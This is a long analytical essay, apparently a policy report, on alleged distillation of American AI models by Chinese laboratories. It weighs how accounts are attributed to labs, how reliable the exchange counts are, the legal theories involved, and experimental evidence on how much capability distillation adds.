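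The agencies' account, unlike Anthropic's, also covers GPT, Gemini and Grok models. For example, the agencies say that Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. But their figure of "millions of exchanges" is much vaguer than Anthropic's figures, which total about 190 million for May to July alone. The agencies may also have drawn on the companies' own evidence, so the advisory may not be an independent check on Anthropic's claims.

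### Chinese denials and Musk's admission

China's foreign ministry called the advisory's accusations unfounded and said the country's progress came from self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

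*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless but also described distillation as a common practice that American companies use too. Calling the practice common does not deny that Chinese companies distilled American models. Beijing had already made a counter-accusation in July, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

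Elon Musk has supported the ministry's point that distillation is common practice. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts that Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent. He added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". His admission about xAI is credible because it was against his own company's interest. His remark about the rest of the industry is weaker evidence, since he had an obvious reason to present xAI's conduct as normal. He gave no indication of scale, so his testimony does not show whether xAI's distillation resembled the campaigns that Anthropic describes.

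### How companies link accounts to a laboratory

A distiller can spread its requests over thousands of accounts that seem unrelated, so the company that runs the model has to work out which accounts belong together and then who controls them.

To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for accounts that behave alike. One request for a data analysis with complete reasoning is normal, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

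To identify the laboratory, Anthropic compares internet addresses, technical details of the computers sending requests, and the requests' metadata. It says that metadata led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Other companies sometimes confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Timing helped Anthropic identify MiniMax. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A coordinated group that switches this quickly and sends repetitive requests looks more like a distiller than an ordinary customer, although ordinary customers also switch to new models.

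Anthropic expresses high confidence in these attributions. Outsiders cannot check them without the logs, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips. Still, metadata that identifies individual employees would be strong evidence that people at a laboratory sent the requests, though weaker evidence that its management had approved them. In June, Anthropic attributed the Alibaba case to "operators affiliated with" Alibaba.

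### Training data, grading and research help

Chinese laboratories have used Claude in at least three ways, and the number of exchanges has a different meaning for each.

The most familiar use is to collect training data. Anthropic says Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, then turned the results into supervised fine-tuning examples for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. At its peak, this campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Moonshot and DeepSeek collected data partly by forwarding customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests and presented Claude's answers to customers as Kimi's.

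A laboratory can also use Claude as the grader in reinforcement learning, so that its own model learns from Claude's judgement without imitating Claude's text. Anthropic says that DeepSeek did this with written marking criteria, and that Z.ai and Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of answers. Grading can take many exchanges but return little data. For example, if a model attempts each of 50,000 problems 16 times and Claude scores every attempt, the laboratory makes 800,000 exchanges but may receive little more than a score from each.

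Claude can also help a laboratory's engineers directly. Alibaba used it to develop infrastructure and training environments and to research new model designs, and SenseTime used it to start and monitor training runs. The three US agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. These uses are not distillation, because they don't require training a model on Claude's replies. They can still speed up a laboratory's research, and blocking the collection of training data would not necessarily prevent them.

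Analysts would need separate counts for these uses to measure how much distillation contributed. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Z.ai and said that most of them served to clean up material the company had already collected. Counting each exchange as a new training example would therefore greatly overstate the amount of data.

### Why the counts can be too low or too high

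Companies can count only the traffic they detect, and laboratories can obtain a model's outputs without sending it any requests. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells access to American models in China for as much as 70 to 90 percent below official prices. Some resellers keep their customers' exchanges and sell them to AI developers. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts and that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. Anthropic gives no count of exchanges for SenseTime, or for MiniMax in September, so the published figures may omit much of what these two companies collected.

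The same market can also make the counts too high. Its customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, many of whom just want to use Claude. In February Anthropic described one reselling network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If analysts assigned all the traffic from a shared account to one laboratory, they would count other people's requests as that laboratory's, so they have to attribute each request separately.

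Some exchanges produce nothing useful for training. In one trial of more than 12,000 requests, most of an unnamed laboratory's attempts to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning failed. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges when it forwarded customers' requests, so it may have discarded the rest. Buyers of transcripts can also get poor data. Uren notes that some resellers charge for a frontier model but secretly send the request to a cheaper one.

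Exchanges also vary greatly in size. A model working as an agent may need a new request for every file it reads or command it runs. If an average task took 50 requests, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to about 3 million tasks. That would still be many more than the roughly 320,000 records of office tasks that the K2 Team kept from Kimi K2.6, or the 52,000 short examples that the Stanford researchers needed to fine-tune LLaMA in 2023.

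### Is distillation the "critical core" of Chinese development?

The three agencies state that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' model development and not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. In February, Anthropic made the more limited claim that the laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

The scale of distillation shows that a laboratory found the data worth collecting, but not how well it would have done without the data. When access is 90 percent below the official price, even data of modest value may be worth collecting in bulk. Volume alone also cannot settle whether distillation is central or supplementary. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens. That is only 2 percent of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot pretrained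 Kimi K2, but it is an enormous amount for fine-tuning. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

Some behaviour suggests that the laboratories value distillation highly. Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first, and MiniMax changed course within a day of a new model's release. The anonymous source who partly blamed GLM-5.5's delay on better defences against distillation gave more direct evidence, because that account describes what happened when access became harder. But MiniMax and Z.ai have evidently not replaced research with copied outputs, since Epoch AI found that they use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

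DeepSeek's low February count has been used as an argument against the agencies' view. Sokhansanj argued in July that 150,000 exchanges might be just ordinary industry practice, yet DeepSeek was among China's strongest developers. The September figure of 12.1 million in two weeks considerably weakens that argument. But it does not show how DeepSeek built its earlier models, and the agencies' evidence about those has a problem with dates.

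### The dates in the advisory

The agencies list 12 American models and say DeepSeek distilled data from them "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, before most of those American models came out.

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3, December 2024 |
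| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Updated V3, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | Updated R1, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Updated R1, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025, after an experimental version the same day |

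The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not OpenAI product names but may refer to GPT-4o mini (July 2024) and GPT-4.1 nano (April 2025). At most three of the 12 models could therefore have contributed to the original V3 or R1. OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 most resembled, is not on the list.

Most of the conflict would be resolved if the agencies meant later versions of V3 and R1, but they describe R1 as "released in early 2025", which fits the original. The period they give also ends too soon for some of the models. Nobody could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025 because Anthropic had not yet released it, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out only in August.

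The difference also matters for the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the report on the original V3, so only data collected before December 2024 could support the objection. Regardless of distillation, the figure is a poor measure of total cost because it covers only the final training run and not the earlier research.

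Moonshot's list also has odd entries, including GPT-3, an old and much weaker model, and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released under a licence that permits almost any use. The agencies' lists are therefore unreliable evidence that a particular American model helped to train a particular Chinese one. The agencies may still be right about distillation in general, which Anthropic documents in more detail.

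### Did Moonshot use Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3?

The agencies also say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had made a similar accusation in July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July.

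Xian left out an earlier period of access. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the US government restricted it on 12 June, two days after Anthropic's letter, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Moonshot could therefore have had about 17 days of access, spread over the five weeks before K3's launch.

That is too little time to collect data, pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and finish the later stages, but it could be enough to influence the last part of training. The K2 Team spent 13.3 days on reinforcement learning for a much smaller model. Xian's dates therefore rule out Fable as the source of most of K3's training, though Fable could have supplied some late fine-tuning data.

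Anthropic has not publicly backed the agencies' claim. Its September account of Moonshot's campaign mentions the older Opus models but not Fable. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it describes attempts on Fable only in Z.ai's case. Z.ai gave up on collecting Fable's hacking skills and turned to models with weaker safeguards. The agencies may have evidence from cloud providers or resold transcripts that Anthropic lacks or did not publish. Anthropic does say that Moonshot trained its models on exchanges with Claude, so K3 may have benefited from older Claude models even if it did not benefit from Fable.

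### Breach of contract or theft?

Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called Moonshot's alleged distillation "a heist". Google calls unauthorised distillation both a breach of its terms of service and a form of intellectual property theft. The claim of breach is much easier to defend, because a customer who agrees not to train rival models on the outputs and then does has broken the contract.

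Sokhansanj considers several legal grounds for calling distillation theft and finds most of them weak. Distillation does not copy the model's code, and American copyright law does not treat an AI system as the author of its outputs. Patents protect particular inventions, which a distiller does not necessarily use. Trade-secret law requires the owner to make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, but anyone with an account can obtain the model's ordinary answers.

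The trade-secret argument is stronger when a distiller obtains something that ordinary customers cannot. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a US appeals court allowed a claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes from a website to proceed, although each quote was public. Sokhansanj thinks the case differs from distillation because it involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. He accepts that obtaining full hidden reasoning traces would change the analysis, but wrote in July that there was no evidence distillers had done this. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained such traces. If so, a claim over the traces would be more plausible than one over ordinary answers, though a court would still have to decide whether they qualify as trade secrets.

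It may be easier to prosecute how a distiller gained access to a rival's model than the training itself. The Supreme Court's reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) generally excludes ordinary breaches of terms of service. Using false identities or other people's credentials to get back in after a ban could still break that law, and paying with stolen credit cards is fraud whatever the buyer does with the model.

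Existing export controls offer little help against distillation. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export administration, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model".

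## How much capability does distillation add?

A follower that has collected a rival's outputs still has to use them to build a better model. The gain depends on how the follower uses them and on what it could have used instead.

### Where a rival's outputs enter training

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four uses for a stronger model's outputs. A follower can train on text the model writes, train on its reasoning traces, have it clean other data, or have it grade the follower's own model.

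New text can be used at any stage of training, but pretraining needs enormous amounts. The K2 Team used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. At the $15 per million output tokens that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3, that much text would cost $150 million. Even with a 90 percent discount on the grey market, it would cost $15 million, and the traffic would be hard to hide. Followers can produce pretraining text more easily by running open-weight models on their own machines, so they have good reason to reserve a closed model's answers and reasoning traces for supervised fine-tuning, which needs far less data.

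When a teacher model cleans data, it reads existing material, removes duplicates and errors, and passes on a small amount of better text. The student may never see most of what the teacher writes. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Allen Institute for AI's open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most distillation is of this fairly mundane kind. Many models can do the work, though one is usually best at it.

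A grader matters most when no simple program can check the answer. CNAS points out that anyone can verify that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large program still has all its features after translation into another programming language. A follower that trains its model on long, open-ended tasks may therefore gain more from using a rival's model to grade its own model's work than from training on the rival model's answers.

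### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Distillation originally meant something narrower. As Toner notes, Google researchers developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small model on a larger one's full probabilities, as Cursor later did within Composer 2, but first softened them with a "temperature", T:

p_i = e^(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ e^(z_j ÷ T)

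Here z_i is the teacher's raw score for answer i. If three answers have scores of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 87, 12 and 2 percent. At T = 4 they are about 51, 31 and 19 percent, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks the less likely answers.

A teacher model's probabilities can replace a great deal of training data. In one of the 2015 experiments, a speech model trained on the full dataset classified 58.9 percent of short sound segments correctly. When trained on only 3 percent of the data, it classified 44.5 percent correctly using just the correct labels and 57.0 percent using the teacher's probabilities.

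Lambert points out that followers cannot do this with a closed language model, because the API does not reveal the necessary probabilities. They could try to estimate them by repeating a request and counting the replies, but the number of repetitions needed is

n = p(1 − p) ÷ s²

where p is the probability and s is the acceptable standard error. Estimating a 10 percent probability to within one percentage point takes 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.01² = 900 repetitions, and that covers a single token. Followers therefore train on the text itself, which Lambert considers better described as synthetic data.

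### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

Reinforcement learning raises the average score of the answers the student tends to give. To estimate that average, the developer needs the student's own attempts, because a teacher's solution shows what a different model tends to do.

In principle, a developer can correct for the difference by multiplying the influence of each borrowed attempt by

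w = student's probability of writing it ÷ teacher's probability of writing it

The correction breaks down for long answers. If the student gives every token in a 1,000-token solution 99 percent of the probability the teacher gave it, the weight w is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, and the solution has almost no influence on training. A few other solutions may get very large weights, which makes the result unstable. The teacher's solutions also omit many of the mistakes the student makes and needs to learn to avoid.

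The follower therefore has to generate the attempts on its own chips. According to Lambert, this accounts for most of the computation in reinforcement learning. He had expected the controversy over distillation to die down because the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning.

Borrowed answers can still make reinforcement learning much cheaper to start. DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at one problem, and it learns nothing if they all fail. If the student succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 is

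1 − (1 − s)^16

If a model succeeds on 0.1 percent of attempts and makes 16 attempts at each problem, only 1.6 percent of problems produce a success to learn from. If fine-tuning on a rival's solutions first raises the success rate to 5 percent, that share rises to 56 percent, giving the model 35 times as many useful problems for the same number of attempts. A model that already succeeds 20 percent of the time has little to gain, because 97 percent of its problems are useful without distillation. Distillation should therefore save the most on tasks that the follower's model can barely do.

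Another method, on-policy distillation, combines the two approaches. The student generates the attempt, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token the student generated. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists it among the forms of distillation that developers now use in their leading models.

In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from larger models' text and scored 55.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800. On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, so a follower can use it with its own larger models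 or with open-weight ones, but not with Claude through an API. Better defences around closed models would therefore not affect this form of distillation.

### What experiments have found

Early experiments suggested that imitation taught a model little beyond style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the best imitations competitive with ChatGPT. But on tests of knowledge and skill, the imitations closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would do better to improve the pretrained model.

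The result still explains why a follower cannot make up for weak pretraining by copying. But the student models were small, their pretraining was poor by current standards, and ChatGPT's answers at the time did not include long reasoning traces.

DeepSeek ran a more relevant comparison for its 2025 report on R1, training the same pretrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. In one run, it applied reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, without example answers. In the other, it fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, which it had prepared mainly with R1, and used no reinforcement learning. All scores are percentages.

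| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B after distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning score of 47 percent was respectable, so a badly run experiment probably does not explain distillation's large advantage. Two months later, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that an improved algorithm brought the same Qwen model to 50 percent on the AIME, while standard GRPO reached only 30.

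That advantage came from a much larger teacher that had already gone through expensive reinforcement learning. A small model can clearly gain a lot from such a teacher at little expense. A developer like Moonshot may gain less, because its student is one of the largest models in the world and may already solve most of the problems the teacher can solve. The distilled model scored below R1 on all three tests, and DeepSeek concluded that moving past the current limits would still require stronger pretrained models and more reinforcement learning.

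R1-Zero shows how much a large model can improve without example traces. DeepSeek trained it by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained version of V3, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with several thousand examples of clearer reasoning. R1 reached 79.8 percent after those examples and several further training stages, so the examples can explain only part of the nine-point difference between the two models. DeepSeek says it prepared the examples partly from R1-Zero's output.

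R1-Zero shows that a developer can do without a rival's reasoning traces in the later stages of training, but its pretraining data included some of a rival's text. In the version of the report that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add them deliberately.

Very small sets of traces can also have a large effect. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model, then chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples in 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Its AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3 percent, or one more problem out of 30. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples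 gave 36.7 percent.

So the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. The 1,000 examples are also unlikely to have taught the model much new mathematics. Qwen had seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, and the traces probably showed it how to use that knowledge at greater length. *Controllable AI* makes the same point about supervised fine-tuning in general.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence that distillation can expand the range of problems a model can solve. They let models try each problem many times and counted the problems solved at least once. Given enough attempts, the original models solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning, which had mainly become more reliable on problems the originals could already solve. A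 version distilled from R1 solved more problems than the original model it was built on. The experiments used fairly small models and short reinforcement learning runs, so they may underestimate what reinforcement learning achieves at the largest scale.

The best model is not always the best teacher. Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build reasoning data for *OpenThoughts* (2025). They found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than the larger DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests. Lambert, drawing on practice, says that adding a particular teacher's outputs can unexpectedly make a student worse. A follower that loses access to the strongest closed model may therefore lose less than the difference in test scores suggests, and it needs considerable skill to benefit from the access it has.

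For current frontier models, the evidence is much thinner. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains on agentic tasks, programming and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories took. It also found that the gains can spread to biology and hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic gave no scores, model sizes or numbers of exchanges with these statements. The experiments with small sets of traces make the claim plausible, but we can't convert "significant" into months.

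According to *Do your capabilities homework*, Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1, a model near the frontier, without distillation and with very little AI-generated data. By contrast, recent reports on open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra describe heavy use of both. Microsoft's model shows that a company can do without distillation if it can afford to replace it with computing power and human experts, but not how long a Chinese developer with fewer chips would need to do the same. Reasoning traces are also now so common on the web that it would be difficult to keep them out of pretraining entirely.

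### Estimating the number of tokens

Lambert made the best-known attempt to convert exchanges into training data. He started with Anthropic's February figures, in which Moonshot and MiniMax accounted for nearly all of the 16 million exchanges, and assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange:

16 million × 10,000 = 160 billion tokens

16 million × 25,000 = 400 billion tokens

Lambert rounded the range to 150–400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contained about 20 billion tokens, so the exchanges would amount to roughly eight to 20 such sets. He considered a set ten times the size of Olmo 3's quite reasonable and thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

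The calculation assumes that the laboratories could use every exchange and that all the tokens were new. The second assumption is doubtful for agents, because each request usually includes the conversation so far. Suppose an agent completes a task in 50 requests, and each exchange adds 500 tokens. The first exchange contains 500 tokens and the last contains 25,000, so the average is 12,750, well within Lambert's range. But the whole task contains only 25,000 new tokens. At that rate, 16 million exchanges would yield 8 billion new tokens, less than half of Olmo 3's set.

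At the same range, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10 to 24 percent of the amount Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. It is even less believable that Alibaba fine-tuned its models on that much text from Claude. Much of the volume was probably repeated context, grading, data cleaning or research help.

CNAS compares Lambert's estimate of the total with the data used to fine-tune R1, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. It says that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third of Lambert's range is 50 to 133 billion tokens, about eight to 21 times R1's set, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The companies' shares were also very unequal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, less than the R1 set.

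Counting the tokens that end up in training can also understate how much compute the follower saved, because developers generate far more text than they keep. The Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU-hours to make synthetic data, while DeepSeek's full training run for V3 took about 2.8 million, though on different chips. Lambert therefore calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, since a laboratory that cannot buy enough chips can pay an API provider to generate data on the provider's chips. Evading an API ban is also much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

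### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of distilling Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. He said the company had built a sophisticated internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026). But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) also quotes him as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation.

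Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, questioned the accusation because of the timing, as did the Moonshot employee Randy Xian. The dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) weaken that argument, because Fable was also available from 9 June until its suspension on 12 June. Moonshot was already using proxy accounts to reach other Claude models, so it could have used Fable the same way for about three days, five weeks before K3 came out on 16 July.

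Three days would have been enough to collect useful data. By Anthropic's figures, Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day across Claude models from May to July. At that rate, it could have collected 750,000 exchanges with Fable before the suspension. Under Lambert's assumption, that would be 7.5 to 19 billion tokens, about 1.2 to 3 times the estimated size of R1's fine-tuning set. Even if only one exchange in 100 was usable, Moonshot would have had 7,500 examples, compared with the 1,000 in *s1*. It would then have had 34 days to train on them.

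Fable could therefore have contributed to K3's later training, but K3's design is older. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes K3 as essentially a larger version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that Moonshot released in 2025. He identifies one new component in K3, which is similar to a design in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Moonshot could not have obtained that architecture by training on Claude's answers.

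The public evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is much stronger than the evidence that it used those three days to distill Fable. Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation when it launched Fable. In its September report, Anthropic described a system at Moonshot for extracting reasoning traces, which fits Kratsios's remark about an internal platform, but said that the Chinese campaigns targeted the older Opus models.

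The difference may not matter much for K3's abilities. If Moonshot had already collected millions of exchanges with Opus, Fable would have added only what its answers taught K3 that Opus's had not. K3's larger size and Moonshot's stated efficiency gain could account for most of K3's progress over K2. Distillation may still have improved K3's performance on particular tasks, especially in programming and agent work, but no public experiment separates that improvement from the effect of Moonshot's own reinforcement learning.

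### What share do experts give to distillation?

The US agencies give distillation the largest role, but they base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are better evidence of demand for distillation than of how much capability it adds.

CNAS argues that it "would be a remarkable strategic error" for these companies to invest so much without a return. This is a fair argument that distillation brings some benefit, but the data is so cheap that the benefit need not be large. CNAS also cites Chinese researchers, including Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that the country's AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS takes to mean distillation.

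Its more useful evidence is that China has a relatively undeveloped industry for expert-written data and reinforcement learning tasks, which American developers buy from companies such as Scale AI and Mechanize. Chinese developers might therefore struggle to replace Claude's outputs quickly. But the industry may be small partly because distillation is cheaper. China has plenty of mathematicians and programmers, and losing access to American models would give its AI companies a strong reason to hire them.

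The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models follow American ones too regularly for independent innovation to be the better explanation, and that the American lead might be far larger than seven months without distillation. But the lag has not been very regular, ranging from four to 14 months in Epoch AI's data. Published research, similar growth in computing power and the example of a successful American launch could also keep a follower a fairly constant distance behind.

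Test scores do not show how much capability distillation adds, either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce that pattern, since some skills may be easier to extract from a teacher model's answers. Chinese developers could also produce it by focusing their limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

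Toner gives distillation a smaller role. She told the Senate committee in April that public information does not show how significant it is. She thinks the extent of the campaigns suggests at least some benefit, but that distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason Chinese companies can follow so quickly. She considers several other factors at least as important, including the companies' own innovation. The same campaigns led the agencies to call distillation central, but Toner gave her more cautious reading before Anthropic published its much larger counts.

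Lambert's judgement rests more on experience of training models. He wrote in February that distillation can help a laboratory catch up faster, with massive gains in areas where it has no training pipeline. But he did not consider it crucial to the Chinese laboratories' later-stage training, and he doubted that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag. Part of his case looks weaker now, because he called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and probably the work of a small team, and Anthropic later attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks. His point about reinforcement learning still holds, because a laboratory has to generate its own attempts however many of Claude's answers it has saved.

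R1-Zero supports an even more sceptical view. If the largest gains come from reinforcement learning, and a model can begin it without borrowed examples, losing access to American models should slow Chinese developers only a little. This argument is less convincing beyond mathematics. DeepSeek could check R1-Zero's answers automatically, and V3 already solved some of the problems. An agent working on an hours-long task may almost never succeed at first, and a simple program may be unable to grade the result. A rival's examples and judgements help most in these conditions, and Anthropic says the 2026 campaigns focused on agentic work, programming and reasoning.

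Distilled models can also surpass their teachers at some tasks. The White House said in April that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Lambert similarly attributes Claude Sonnet's temporary lead over Anthropic's larger Opus largely to good distillation from unfinished versions of Opus. Developers can add their own reinforcement learning after distillation, so a model that outperforms its teacher may still have gained much of its capability from that teacher.

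Epoch AI's estimate that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, though less than tenfold, allows a rough conversion into time. If the saving is threefold and the frontier's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, distillation is worth

log(3) ÷ log(12) = 0.44 years, or about five months.

If methods improve tenfold a year, meaning effective compute grows 41-fold a year, the figure is three and a half months. Either contribution would be large compared with a measured lag of two to eight months.

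But these figures compare distillation with having no teacher. If the follower could get a twofold saving from open-weight teachers, the closed models would contribute only the remaining factor of 1.5, or about one to two months. Nobody has measured how much of the saving open-weight models could provide, and that share differs between companies. A Chinese developer in fifth place can learn from the best Chinese open-weight model, which may already include capability its makers distilled from Claude. The developer in first place has no better open-weight teacher, so cutting off access to American models could delay China as a whole more than it would delay most individual Chinese companies.

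## How much moves when researchers change employers?

A developer can use the answers from a rival's model to help train its own, but those answers do not show how the rival trained its model. The people who ran that training know much of this, and they take the knowledge with them when they change employers.

### What a recruit knows

Economists call knowledge tacit when it is hard to write down or to separate from the person who has it. People mostly acquire it by doing the work. As Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) explain in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, it therefore spreads best through training or when people move. In AI, tacit knowledge includes a sense of which results from small training runs will hold up at a larger scale and when a run is about to fail. It also includes knowledge of ideas that did not work, which papers seldom report.

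Suppose a developer can think of 20 fixes for a training problem, and only one works. If it tests them one at a time in random order, it will need an average of (20 + 1) ÷ 2 = 10.5 tests to find the one that works. A recruit who remembers that 15 of the 20 failed reduces the average to (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3. At two weeks per test, the recruit saves the developer an average of 15 weeks. A developer with enough chips to run all 20 tests at once would save computing power but hardly any time. Knowledge of failures may therefore save more time for a follower that is short of chips.

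Much of what a recruit knows is general skill, such as how to find the fault in a failing training run, which employees may use anywhere. The exact mix of training data and the results of unpublished experiments are the employer's secrets. Failed experiments are harder to classify. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most US state trade secret law, can protect the finding that a process does not work, but a researcher cannot forget that finding when changing jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce nearly all non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow called legal rights "only a partial barrier" to the spread of information through job changes, because it is hard to define an item of information sharply. Copying files before leaving counts as theft rather than hiring.

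Hiring also differs from the other channels because the old employer loses the researcher. OpenAI could publish a paper and keep the researchers who wrote it, but a departure may slow the leader as well as help the follower, and both effects would shorten the lag. But some knowledge may flow back to the old employer. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, a study of semiconductor firms, found that firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them.

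### How economists measure learning by hiring

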